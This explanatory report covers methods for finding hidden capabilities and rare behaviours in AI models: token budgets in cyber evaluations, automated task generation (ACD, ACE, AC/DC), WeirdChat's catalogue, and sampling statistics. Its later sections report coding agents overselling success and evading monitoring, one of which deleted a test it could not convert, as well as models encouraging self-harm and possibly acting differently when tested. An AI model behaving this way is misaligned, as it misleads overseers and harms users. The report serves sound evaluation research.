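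The success rate on HealthBench appeared to rise most with repeated attempts, from 50.1% to 78.4%, but marking errors may explain part of the rise. For this comparison, the team counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median. The judge model's scores typically differed from those of two stronger judges by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and were higher about as often as lower. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average. But this measure counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts passes, so each extra attempt adds another chance that a wrong answer passes because the judge scored it too high.

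### Why it helps if an agent can check its work

The institute suggests that extra tokens help most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and fix the bug. Each round uses tokens but also gives the agent new information. An agent answering a medical question without tools can only reread what it has written.

The feedback experiment partly supports this. On Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the scaffold told agents whether their answers were right and 9.3 points when it did not. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the same feedback made no significant difference to whether an agent eventually succeeded. This may be because agents on those benchmarks could already run code to test their answers.

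The HealthBench result is harder to explain this way. In half the runs, agents received a score after every answer, yet the larger budget added only 0.5 points in those runs, compared with 0.1 in the runs without scores. The experiment does not show why the gains were so small. The scores may have helped little because a total score does not show which criterion an answer missed. The questions may also depend on knowledge that the model either has or lacks, or the judge may not detect further improvement.

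Telling the agent whether it has succeeded is realistic for programming and formal proofs, because the results can often be checked. Someone asking an open-ended expert question usually has no such check, so the score with feedback will overstate what that person could get from the model.

### How a token limit shortens a time horizon

The institute estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve of the model's success rate against the time each cyber task would take a human expert. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

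Suppose an agent can solve every task in a set but needs 1 million tokens for each hour the task would take a human. The six tasks take a human 15 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 2 hours, 4 hours and 8 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the agent solves the first four and runs out of tokens on the last two. Its measured horizon is between 2 and 4 hours, and its failures look like those of an agent that lacks the skill for long tasks. With a limit of 10 million tokens, it solves all six. Its horizon is now longer than any task in the set, so the test can no longer measure it.

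The institute's own estimates also rise with larger token budgets. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate of one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models available, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, in May 2026 the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. An estimate of 14 hours therefore relies on extending the fitted curve beyond the longest task the institute had described. The institute had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It also said then that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token limit, because the newest models hardly ever failed.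 It keeps that limit for its long-term trend so that results remain measurable and comparable, but acknowledges that these results understate what models can do.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, found a similar effect when it measured models' time horizons, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the work, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the company reran the model's failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens. Rerunning only the failures also gave the model a second chance at those tasks, so the larger budget may not account for the whole rise.

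### Why the trend becomes steeper

The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released in the year before the July summary, the trend in 80% horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This implies that the larger budget multiplied newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', since an equal factor would have raised every estimate without changing the doubling time.

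For example, suppose a larger budget raises an older model's horizon from 15 to 30 minutes (invented figures), and raises that of a model released a year later from 2 to 14 hours. The horizon then grows eightfold in a year at the small budget, or three doublings, and 28-fold at the large budget, or 4.8 doublings, which is 60% more doublings. The measured rate of progress between the same two models can therefore depend on the budget.

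The news site The Decoder, reporting on the July summary, gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. The 60% figure does not apply to the institute's better-known estimate of 4.7 months, which covers an earlier period, from late 2024 to February 2026. Both trends are based on a small number of models.

### Tokens and human time

The degree to which a token limit distorts a time horizon depends on how quickly token use grows with task length. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, the institute compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled human would take. It reports a power law, in which one quantity is proportional to the other raised to a fixed exponent, here between about 0.7 and 1.0. It also gives rounded token counts of thousands for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and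 billions for a one-week task.

The institute does not specify which quantity the exponent applies to, and its numbers do not fit together if tokens are the dependent variable. In that case,

tokens = a × (human time)ᵇ

where a is a constant and b is the exponent. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an hour-long task would need between 60⁰·⁷ and 60 times as many tokens, or about 18 to 60 times. Going from thousands to millions is an increase of roughly a thousandfold, which requires an exponent of about 1.7.

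The institute's figures fit better if the relationship is reversed, so that human time is proportional to tokens raised to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.7, a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs about 350 times as many tokens. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, an hour-long task would take about 1.7 million, which is consistent with the rounded figures. A 40-hour week of work would still take only about 340 million tokens, fewer than the billions the institute gives.

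The horizon estimates also favour this reading. When the budget rose twentyfold, the horizons rose six- or sevenfold. They would rise about eightfold with human time as the dependent variable and an exponent of 0.7, and at least twentyfold under the opposite reading. This is only a rough check, because agents also fail long tasks for reasons unrelated to tokens. The institute itself describes token use as growing in proportion to human time, and says the full analysis is still to come.

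Whichever way the exponent applies, individual tasks can be far from the trend. In the May tests, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with no more than 2.5 million tokens each, although the rounded figures suggest that even a task that takes a human one hour would need millions of tokens. Evaluators can use human time to set a first token budget for a group of tasks, but it won't reliably predict how many tokens a particular task needs.

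### What larger tests cost

In the March study, an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost around $3,550 per model. Costs vary widely between models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run of The Last Ones at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

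On the institute's cyber tasks, every doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's score, so each further gain takes more tokens than the last. As an illustration, the institute describes a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

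Irregular, a security company that worked with the institute on the March study, suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget this cost is high because almost nothing succeeds. As the budget grows, the cost falls because more attempts finish, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that can no longer succeed. An evaluator looking for hidden capabilities may still have to go beyond the budget with the lowest cost per success, since a smaller budget would miss tasks that an agent solves only after using many tokens.

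Evaluators can also use fewer tokens by making fewer attempts. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate of the model's score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it eliminated 57 to 97% of the planned runs. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. It does not show how long each attempt should be.

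Agents also leave much of a large budget unused or waste it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents could check their remaining budget, yet both finished with more than half of their allowance for model use left. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that made its last improvement after 231 million tokens but kept running until it had used 1 billion. The agents used no tools in 98% of the group's final 1,500 sessions.

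### Choosing a budget and predicting what a larger one would find

Readers often can't tell from published results whether the budget was large enough. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for these benchmarks, 42 did not report a token limit and 28 did not report how many answers an agent could submit. The team recommends publishing both limits with the whole curve, and comparing old and new models over the same range of budgets.

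The institute is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by increasing the token budget until the model stops solving new tasks. A failure below that budget may only mean that the agent needed more tokens, while a failure above it is stronger evidence that the model cannot do the task with that scaffold.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* provides some evidence that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens, a pattern it finds in models from every release period it examines. The budget a test needs also depends on its purpose. When the institute matched open models with closed ones of similar cyber ability, it got the same matches at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, so the smaller budget was enough to rank the models even though it understated their scores.

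An evaluator can confirm that a curve has levelled off only by doing runs beyond that point, and a budget that was sufficient for one model may be too small for its successor. A short test can also rank methods wrongly. On four long programming tasks, Zhang and colleagues' method trailed the best alternative at 175 million tokens but led it at 700 million. Most of their comparisons used one run per method, because a single run can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

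The institute lists predicting the results of expensive runs from cheap ones as an open question. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* with research agents whose best scores rise in steps separated by long flat stretches. Given the first 5 to 20% of a single run, no method did better than assuming the score would stay the same. Several runs together were more useful. Given the first 20% of every run on each task, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the tasks by how much improvement was still to come, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual one. Evaluators could use such a ranking to decide which tasks deserve a larger budget, even without knowing the final scores.

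Other researchers have worked on parts of the problem. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses up to about 100 attempts per task to predict success over as many as 1,000. This method predicts the effect of more attempts of the same length, but not of longer attempts. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats an unfinished run as incomplete information instead of a failure. If an agent stops at 2.5 million tokens without succeeding, the evaluator knows only that it would have needed more, if it could succeed at all. The method combines such runs with completed ones to estimate an upper limit on the tokens a task will need.

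Success at larger token budgets is hardest to predict for tasks that no small-budget run has solved. The success rate on these tasks is zero at every small budget, whether the agent was about to succeed or never would have, so any forecast has to rely on how the model did on other tasks.

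## Automated Capability Discovery: a model that writes tests for another model

A larger token budget helps only on tasks that someone has already written. In Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), one model writes the tasks and another attempts them, without a person choosing the topics. *Beyond Benchmarking* introduced the idea at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) then ran it for thousands of rounds on GPT-4o in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. They hope to find "unknown unknowns", things that benchmark creators do not think to include.

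### How the loop works

Lu and colleagues call the model that writes the tests the scientist and the model under test the subject. One model can play both roles. They call each pass through the loop a generation.

The system keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. Archives like this come from novelty search and related algorithms, as *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) explains. Novelty search rewards a candidate for differing from earlier ones, whether or not it gets closer to a goal. At the start of each generation, the scientist receives a sample from the archive, including the full code of one task that the subject solved. The prompt tells it to write a different task, preferably one that could reveal a surprising ability or failure.

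The scientist then writes a "task family" as a short Python program, in a simplified version of METR's standard task format. A family contains instructions for the subject, two tasks that test the same skill, and a scoring function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a task has a single correct answer, the function can check for it directly. To score a short story or a legal argument, the function calls a judge model based on GPT-4o.

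In the next step, self-correction, the system runs the draft on the subject and shows the scientist the results. The scientist has up to five rounds to fix the code, clarify the instructions, remove unintended ways to succeed and adjust the difficulty. If the scientist never marks the family as finished, the system drops it.

A finished family must pass a novelty filter. An embedding model converts a description of the family into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The description covers the skill being tested, an example instruction, the estimated difficulty and whether the subject succeeded. The system finds the five families in the archive with the closest embeddings, and GPT-4o decides whether the new family is "interestingly new" compared with them.

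The subject attempts each task five times, reasoning in writing before each answer, and the system records a success if at least 60% of the attempts succeed. When the run ends, a clustering program groups the tasks by their embeddings. The scientist picks examples it identifies as surprising from each group and writes a report on the subject's strengths and weaknesses.

### What the GPT-4o run found

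In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the results are useful mainly as an early test of the method. In 5,000 generations, the system collected 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 clusters. The run cost $450, or about $0.34 per new task. Lu and colleagues report about $0.10 per task, but they count every generation, including those that added nothing to the archive.

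In one surprising failure, GPT-4o was asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12. In one surprising success, it solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues about five neighbours, their pets and their drinks. The puzzle was a variant of the well-known Einstein's riddle, and the researchers could not find this version online. Another version, in their appendix, is weaker evidence of reasoning. Its 15 clues match those of a puzzle that the magazine *Life International* published in 1962, so GPT-4o may have remembered the solution.

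Lu and colleagues chose these examples by hand because the automatic methods they tried did not work. Crowd workers marked around 37% of the tasks as surprising, which was too many to be useful. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would find surprising included trivial successes and missed some striking failures. A person therefore still has to pick out any unexpected abilities from the 1,330 results.

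Hand-picking examples did not remove every mistake either. One task published as a success describes an object from several sides. The front view is a square 4 units on each side with a triangle 3 units high on top, 7 units in all, but the side view is only 5 units tall, so no such object can exist. GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid, which would look like a plain triangle from the front.

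### How well the automatic scoring worked

The researchers paid people to check the tasks, allowing up to two minutes for each. These participants, who had used language models before, considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, and the table compares their verdicts with the automatic scores.

| | Automatic score: success | Automatic score: failure |
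|---|---:|---:|
| People: success | 72.2% | 6.4% |
| People: failure | 17.0% | 4.5% |

Lu and colleagues summarise the agreement with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of automatic successes that people also accepted, here 72.2 / (72.2 + 17.0), or 81%. Recall is the share of the answers people accepted that the automatic scoring also accepted, here 72.2 / (72.2 + 6.4), or 92%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

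F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.86

An F1 of 1 would mean perfect agreement. F1 does not count the answers that both sides rejected, and people accepted most of the answers in this survey. A scorer that passed every answer without reading it would therefore have had a precision of 78.5%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.88, slightly better than the real system's 0.86.

The bottom row of the table shows that people rejected 21.5% of the answers, and the automatic scoring marked only about a fifth of those as failures. People agreed with only 41% of all the failures it marked.

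Agreement was lowest on tasks that people rated very difficult. As difficulty rose, people accepted far fewer answers, while the automatic success rate hardly changed. Some of the disagreement may come from participants' mistakes, because two minutes is not long to check a hard problem. Even so, the survey gives little reason to believe a recorded success on a hard task until someone has looked at the answer.

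### ACE: predicting scores to save tests

ACD runs every task it writes, while Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), a method from the Vector Institute in Canada, tests a model on only some of the capabilities it lists and predicts the results for the rest. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes how a scientist model divides a field into capabilities and writes tasks for each. For mathematics, it produced 433 capabilities and 11,800 tasks.

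ACE places the capabilities on a kind of map. In an experiment with a smaller set of 78, an embedding model turned each capability's name, area and description into 512 numbers, and a second step reduced these to two coordinates. Related capabilities, such as two kinds of geometry problem, should end up close together. ACE then treats the subject's score as a function f(z) of the position z and estimates it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every point. The method assumes that nearby points have similar scores. A common formula for the similarity of two points is

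k(z, z′) = σ² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between the points, σ² sets how much scores vary overall, and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The uncertainty about an untested capability z* is then

V(z*) = k(z*, z*) − k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k*

The vector k* lists the similarities between z* and the tested capabilities, K contains the similarities among the tested ones, σₙ² is the noise in the scores, and I is the identity matrix. With one tested capability, no noise and σ² = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − k². A capability half ℓ away from the tested one has an uncertainty of 0.22, and one 2ℓ away has an uncertainty of 0.98. The evaluator would therefore learn more by testing the distant one.

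Active learning means choosing each test for the information it will add. ACE compares two rules for making that choice: pick the capability with the highest uncertainty, or pick the one whose result should most reduce the average uncertainty across the map. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the subject, prediction error fell at a similar rate under both rules, but the second reduced uncertainty faster. On the full set of 433 capabilities, ACE came within 0.01 (root mean squared error) of exhaustive testing after testing fewer than half.

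That is a large saving for someone who wants an overall profile of a model, but it may not help much in finding a hidden capability. The formula for V(z*) uses the positions of the tested capabilities but not their scores, so an unexpectedly high score will not lead to more tests in that part of the map unless the evaluator also re-estimates σ and ℓ. A smooth map is also worst at predicting an isolated skill, one the model has even though it fails at everything similar. The error figure could easily hide such a skill, since a root mean squared error of 0.01 over 433 capabilities would allow one estimate to be wrong by 0.21 if all the others were exact.

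*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* suggests another rule for an evaluator who wants to know where a model excels. The rule, called the upper confidence bound, picks the capability with the highest value of

μ(z) + β√V(z)

where μ(z) is the predicted score and β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. This would follow up high scores as well as gaps in the map.

In its experiments, ACE chose capabilities from a fixed list, and its developers left inventing new ones during a search to future work. The list covered 94% of the mathematical skills that Wikipedia defines, which suggests few gaps among known skills but doesn't show how many other skills are missing. Microsoft's *ADeLe* has a similar limit. It predicts performance on new tasks by rating tasks and models on the same scales. There are 18 scales, including attention and reasoning, according to Cambridge Judge Business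 School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. The prediction would miss a skill that depends on something outside those scales.

### AC/DC: tasks and models that evolve together

ACD and ACE both keep the subject model fixed. The Japanese company Sakana AI changes the models along with the tasks in a system called AC/DC, short for Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, start with at least three models that developers have fine-tuned from the same base model. They make a new model by merging two parents:

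θ_new = θ_base + w₁(θ₁ − θ_base) + w₂(θ₂ − θ_base)

The symbol θ stands for a model's parameters, and each bracket is the change that fine-tuning made to one parent. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much of each change the new model gets. The system then makes small random changes to the result.

Every model attempts the current tasks, and the system records which ones it solves. The system always keeps the best model. It chooses the others by how much their records differ from those of the most similar better models, so it can keep a mediocre model that solves tasks the better ones fail.

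Every few generations the system changes the tasks too. It gives the scientist model an existing task and asks it to make the task harder, make it easier or write a new variant, depending on the current models' average pass rate. The scientist then tries to solve the new task, which exposes errors in the scoring code. A novelty filter compares the task with the three most similar ones in the archive. If no model can solve the new task, the system restores the old one.

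ACD's scientist model also adjusts difficulty, but for a single subject model that never improves. In AC/DC, the tasks can keep getting harder as the models get better. Dai and colleagues measured coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Coverage for eight models was 3.62% higher when the tasks evolved along with the models than when the tasks were fixed. Eight evolved models also beat eight attempts by one ordinary model from the same family, by an average of 2.04%.

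AC/DC aims to build models, so these results are only indirectly relevant to discovering hidden capabilities. A merged model's success on a problem does not show that either parent could have solved it. A model can also do better in the comparison because its answers are shorter. One example of a new capability is a physics question that none of the baseline models got right. Most of their answers ran past a limit of 1,024 tokens, while AC/DC had selected its models under a limit of 512, which favoured brief ones. The baselines may have been able to solve the problem but run out of tokens, much as agents did on the UK AI Security Institute's longer hacking tasks.

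Removing tasks that no model can solve also makes more sense for building models than for discovery. A developer can't use such tasks to decide which models to keep, but an evaluator looking for hidden capabilities would want to set them aside and retry them with a better prompt or a larger budget.

### What the scientist model can imagine

The 25 clusters from the GPT-4o run include poetry, recipes, contract drafting, debugging and logic puzzles. Individual tasks may be new, but the subjects are familiar, and no cluster name mentions computer security or biology. Lu and colleagues sometimes use a weaker standard of discovery. They describe known weaknesses of the small model Llama3-8B as genuine discoveries for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's training data ended before Llama3-8B came out.

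The tasks that the system finds depend partly on which model acts as the scientist. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the tests and GPT-4o still the subject, the system collected 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters. These covered most of the same topics as the first run and added others, such as alien languages and synaesthesia, so the first run had missed whole areas in which GPT-4o could at least produce an answer. By contrast, three shorter runs with GPT-4o as the scientist all produced a similar spread of tasks. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a stable "capability signature" of the subject, but the Sonnet result suggests that much of the signature comes from the scientist. Adding another scientist is therefore likely to reveal more than running the same one for longer, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several.

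After 5,000 generations, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still counted as new. The researchers take this as a sign that the search was unfinished. The rate also depends on how strict the filter is, so it is a poor guide to how much the search had missed.

Sakana's tasks did better on a direct test of originality. Three expert reviewers looked at 47 of them and rated 68.9% as unlike standard benchmark tasks and 37.8% as creative, compared with 10.2% and 6.1% for tasks taken from standard benchmarks. Dai and colleagues still say the fixed scientist model limits what the system can explore, and they call the limited creativity of language models a fundamental bottleneck.

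Systems built in 2026 use newer models but are usually given a narrower task. *AutoSciBench* (2026) generates tasks for a scientific field that the user names, drawing on published research and existing benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a research agent that can build a whole benchmark from one sentence about what it should cover. The agent judges difficulty by other models' scores, and the paper warns that this could produce tasks that are hard only for those models. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well agents write new tasks for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Claude Opus 5 lists the patterns of behavior in DeepSeek's attempts at an existing task, then judges whether the new task brings out the same patterns, so an agent gets no credit for finding an unrelated ability.

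*Generalizable Capability Evaluation* formalizes the difficulty. It defines a capability as a quantity C_T(f), which depends on a model f and its responses to all the tasks in a chosen family T. A scientist model can make T much larger than a human team could, but the evaluation still does not measure any ability outside T.

### What the novelty filter discards

The filter compares a proposed task with the archive, not with what people already know. It can therefore accept a task that every evaluator would find ordinary if the archive has nothing like it. It can also reject a task that closely resembles an old one, even if the model would now solve it.

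If the archive held a failed attempt to attack the cipher AES, the filter might discard a second AES task as a repeat because the two descriptions would be almost the same. In Anthropic's work on AES, a repeated attempt was the one that mattered. GPT-4o can consider difficulty and the subject's earlier result when it applies the filter, so it may keep some of these tasks. But *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) cites the dependence on model judges as a reason novelty remains hard to evaluate.

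Dai and colleagues tested AC/DC without such a filter. Removing it or another single component, such as the random changes to models, lowered the coverage of eight models by between 0.37% and 1.19%, so the filter made a modest difference to the models they built. Nobody has rechecked the rejected tasks to see whether a stronger prompt would have revealed an ability.

An archive can be reused after the search ends. Lu and colleagues ran all 1,330 tasks unchanged on Llama3-8B and found that it lagged GPT-4o most on multi-step problems and least on creative writing. An evaluator could rerun the tasks on each new version of a model and look for those that have gone from failure to success. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* studies whether a fixed set of generated tests can detect changes to an agent. Agents respond differently from run to run,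 so telling a real change from chance requires a statistical rule.

### Short tasks and long skills

ACD allows the subject model one reply of up to 1,000 tokens and no tools, whereas many of the abilities in the UK institute's experiments appeared only after millions of tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's archive contains a cluster of 28 tasks on quantum and post-quantum cryptography, the field HAWK belongs to, and GPT-4o passed 75% of them. Tasks like these can show whether a model knows the field, but the search that broke HAWK was too long to fit in a single reply.

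Performance on short questions gives some information about performance on longer work. *PACE* (2026) predicted models' scores on four agent benchmarks from 100 questions that don't require an agent. The predictions were off by 3.80 percentage points on average, and the predicted ranking of models had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual ranking. The method requires other models' scores on the agent benchmark, and it predicts an average score. It could indicate that a model is strong enough overall to justify longer tests, but it could not identify a long task that nobody has written.

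Lu and colleagues suggest, as future work, having a system like ACD write longer tasks that use tools. Such tasks may be easier than they look. In *ToolGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write problems that should require FEniCSx, a program for solving physical equations. Of 500 attempts, 478 produced a problem whose solution ran and gave the stated answer. Screening for problems that could be solved without FEniCSx removed 222 of these, and GPT-5.5 alone ruled out another 121. That left 135, so about 72% of the working problems did not need the skill they were meant to test.

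### Scoring work beyond the judge's ability

Searching for hidden capabilities matters most when a new model is stronger than the models testing it. Lu and colleagues argue that a judge can often recognise a correct solution that it could not have produced. This is true when a simple check exists. For example, a scientist model can ask for the factors of a number too large for it to factor, and write a scoring function that checks the answer by multiplying the factors. The recovered HAWK key allowed the same kind of check.

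ACE's results in mathematics also support the argument. When its developers checked 180 generated problems by hand, they found eight wrong solutions, seven of which the automatic check had already rejected. The check had also rejected 14 correct solutions, which wastes some tasks but does not make a model appear to have a skill it lacks.

Open-ended work is much harder to score. GPT-4o had a 100% success rate in four of ACD's 25 clusters: legal drafting, recipes, metaphors and emotional dialogue. In advanced mathematics its rate was 54.8%. GPT-4o may have been better at contracts than at equations, but the gap could also have arisen because the judge passed weak contracts along with good ones. The survey found that the scoring accepted many answers that people rejected.

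Flawed tests cause errors in the other direction too. *ProbeLLM* (2026) warns that automated systems often rely on test cases that nobody has validated. ACE's developers propose using a panel of different models to write and check tasks, which would reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. A panel would help less if the model being tested were stronger than every model on it.

ACD's scoring also has only two values. Suppose a new model, asked to design an experiment, proposed an idea that no scientist had thought of. If the judge followed the reasoning, the answer would get a 1, the same as a competent textbook design. It would join a cluster where 98.6% of the tasks were already successes, and its score would give nobody a reason to read it.

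## WeirdChat and unsupervised steering: searching prompts and activations for rare behaviour

Language models occasionally do things nobody asked for, such as answering an English question in Russian. Although these are behaviours rather than capabilities, the methods for finding them matter in a search for hidden capabilities because evaluators miss both for similar reasons. The behaviour or skill may appear in response to only a few prompts, and even then in only a small share of answers.

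In July 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of such behaviours. It describes more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and provides over 175,000 annotated transcripts, all from six models whose parameters anyone can download: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6.

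### How Transluce built WeirdChat

In Automated Capability Discovery, a model chose what to test, while Transluce's team looked for particular kinds of problems: harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, false statements about what the model had done, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation. Some results are fairly harmless. One model made up a name for the user, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. The dangerous results include one model encouraging self-injury when the user had not mentioned it, and another encouraging suicide. Chowdhury and colleagues do not yet have good explanations for these responses.

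Every pattern starts from a single user message, so the catalogue leaves out behaviour that develops over a long conversation. The team used two methods to find these messages. The white-box search uses the model's internal workings to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour. It repeatedly varies its prompts and keeps the most promising ones. The black-box search generates and tests many prompts using only the model's replies, so evaluators could also run it on a model whose parameters are secret.

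A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, then used a rubric of yes-or-no questions to decide whether each response showed the behaviour. Gemma 4 31B was also one of the six models under test. An early version of the self-harm rubric counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. Automated searches often find such errors in a rubric because they keep whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong.

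The problem is worst for rare behaviours. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses, and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. Out of 100,000 responses, the judge would flag about 10 real cases and 100 false ones. A search that favours flagged responses would then collect even more false ones.

The team revised each rubric over several rounds, until the judge consistently agreed with a human reviewer. In each round, the reviewer read transcripts that the search had found using the draft rubric and labelled whether each one showed the behaviour. Where the judge disagreed, a language-model agent rewrote the rubric to match the reviewer's labels. This procedure is probably better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cases, because the reviewer was less likely to see responses that the judge had scored low under the draft rubric.

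The team then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. New samples are necessary because a search also selects prompts that produced the behaviour by chance. If an evaluator tries 100,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, about 100 prompts will appear to work. Repeating those prompts many times would show that each produces the behaviour only about once in a thousand tries.

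Finally, a judge model ranked the patterns by how surprising or dangerous they were. Lu and colleagues had found GPT-4o unreliable at predicting what people would find surprising, though current models may do better. In a catalogue this large, a poor ranking could place an important finding so low that few readers would see it.

### What a measured rate means

Some WeirdChat behaviours appear in 1% of responses and others appear consistently, but these rates apply to prompts that a search selected. A prompt may trigger a behaviour every time even if only one user in ten million would write anything like it.

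Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own targeted searches on its Alignment Science Blog. It treats the frequencies as rough estimates because the researchers were looking for interesting failures and often ended up with details tailored to the models they were studying. If another model has a lower rate, the researchers may not have found the version of the scenario that triggers the failure in that model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

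Researchers can avoid the first of these problems by studying ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests but had deleted one it could not convert. These rates reflect normal use better than WeirdChat's do, but a sample of this size would almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions.

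### How many samples a rare behaviour takes

The pass@k formula for repeated attempts also gives the number of responses, n, that an evaluator needs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, if it appears in each response with probability p:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs 299 responses if it occurs in 1% of them, and about three million if it occurs in one in a million. The same calculation applies to skills that a model shows only occasionally. The UK AI Security Institute's ten attempts at each hacking task would have only about a 10% chance of revealing a skill that works 1% of the time.

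The calculation also works in reverse. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a paper on whether training gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more frequent, derives the highest success rate that is still consistent with n straight failures:

u = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the accepted chance of error, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. After 8,192 failures in a row, u is about 0.00037, so the model may still succeed as often as once in about 2,700 attempts. This limit applies only to the exact wording and settings tested.

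How an evaluator divides samples among prompts can matter more than the number of samples. Suppose one prompt in a thousand triggers a behaviour every time and the rest never do. Sampling 3,000 responses to a single prompt will almost always miss the behaviour, while sampling one response to each of 3,000 different prompts will find it about 95% of the time. If every prompt instead triggers the behaviour once in a thousand responses, both methods work equally well.

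Real sets of prompts and tasks contain a mixture, which changes how fast further sampling pays off. For a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. Yet the failure rate over a whole benchmark often follows a power law, which falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute this to how success rates vary between problems. As a simple illustration, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is

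∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1)

Further attempts quickly solve the problems with moderate success rates, leaving mostly those with very low ones. After 9 attempts, 10% of problems remain unsolved. This falls to 1% after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999. Schaeffer and colleagues use the distribution of success rates to forecast the power law using 100 to 10,000 times less compute. Such forecasts need care because *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* found statistical flaws in the standard ways of fitting these curves.

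### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

If 100 prompts meant to draw out dangerous instructions all fail, a developer may still want to know whether any of 10,000 similar prompts would succeed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting this.

A prompt that fails once may work on another try, and two prompts that both fail may have very different chances of working, such as one in a hundred and one in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and estimate it by sampling many responses and counting the successes. For one exact sentence, they can calculate the probability in a single pass through the model.

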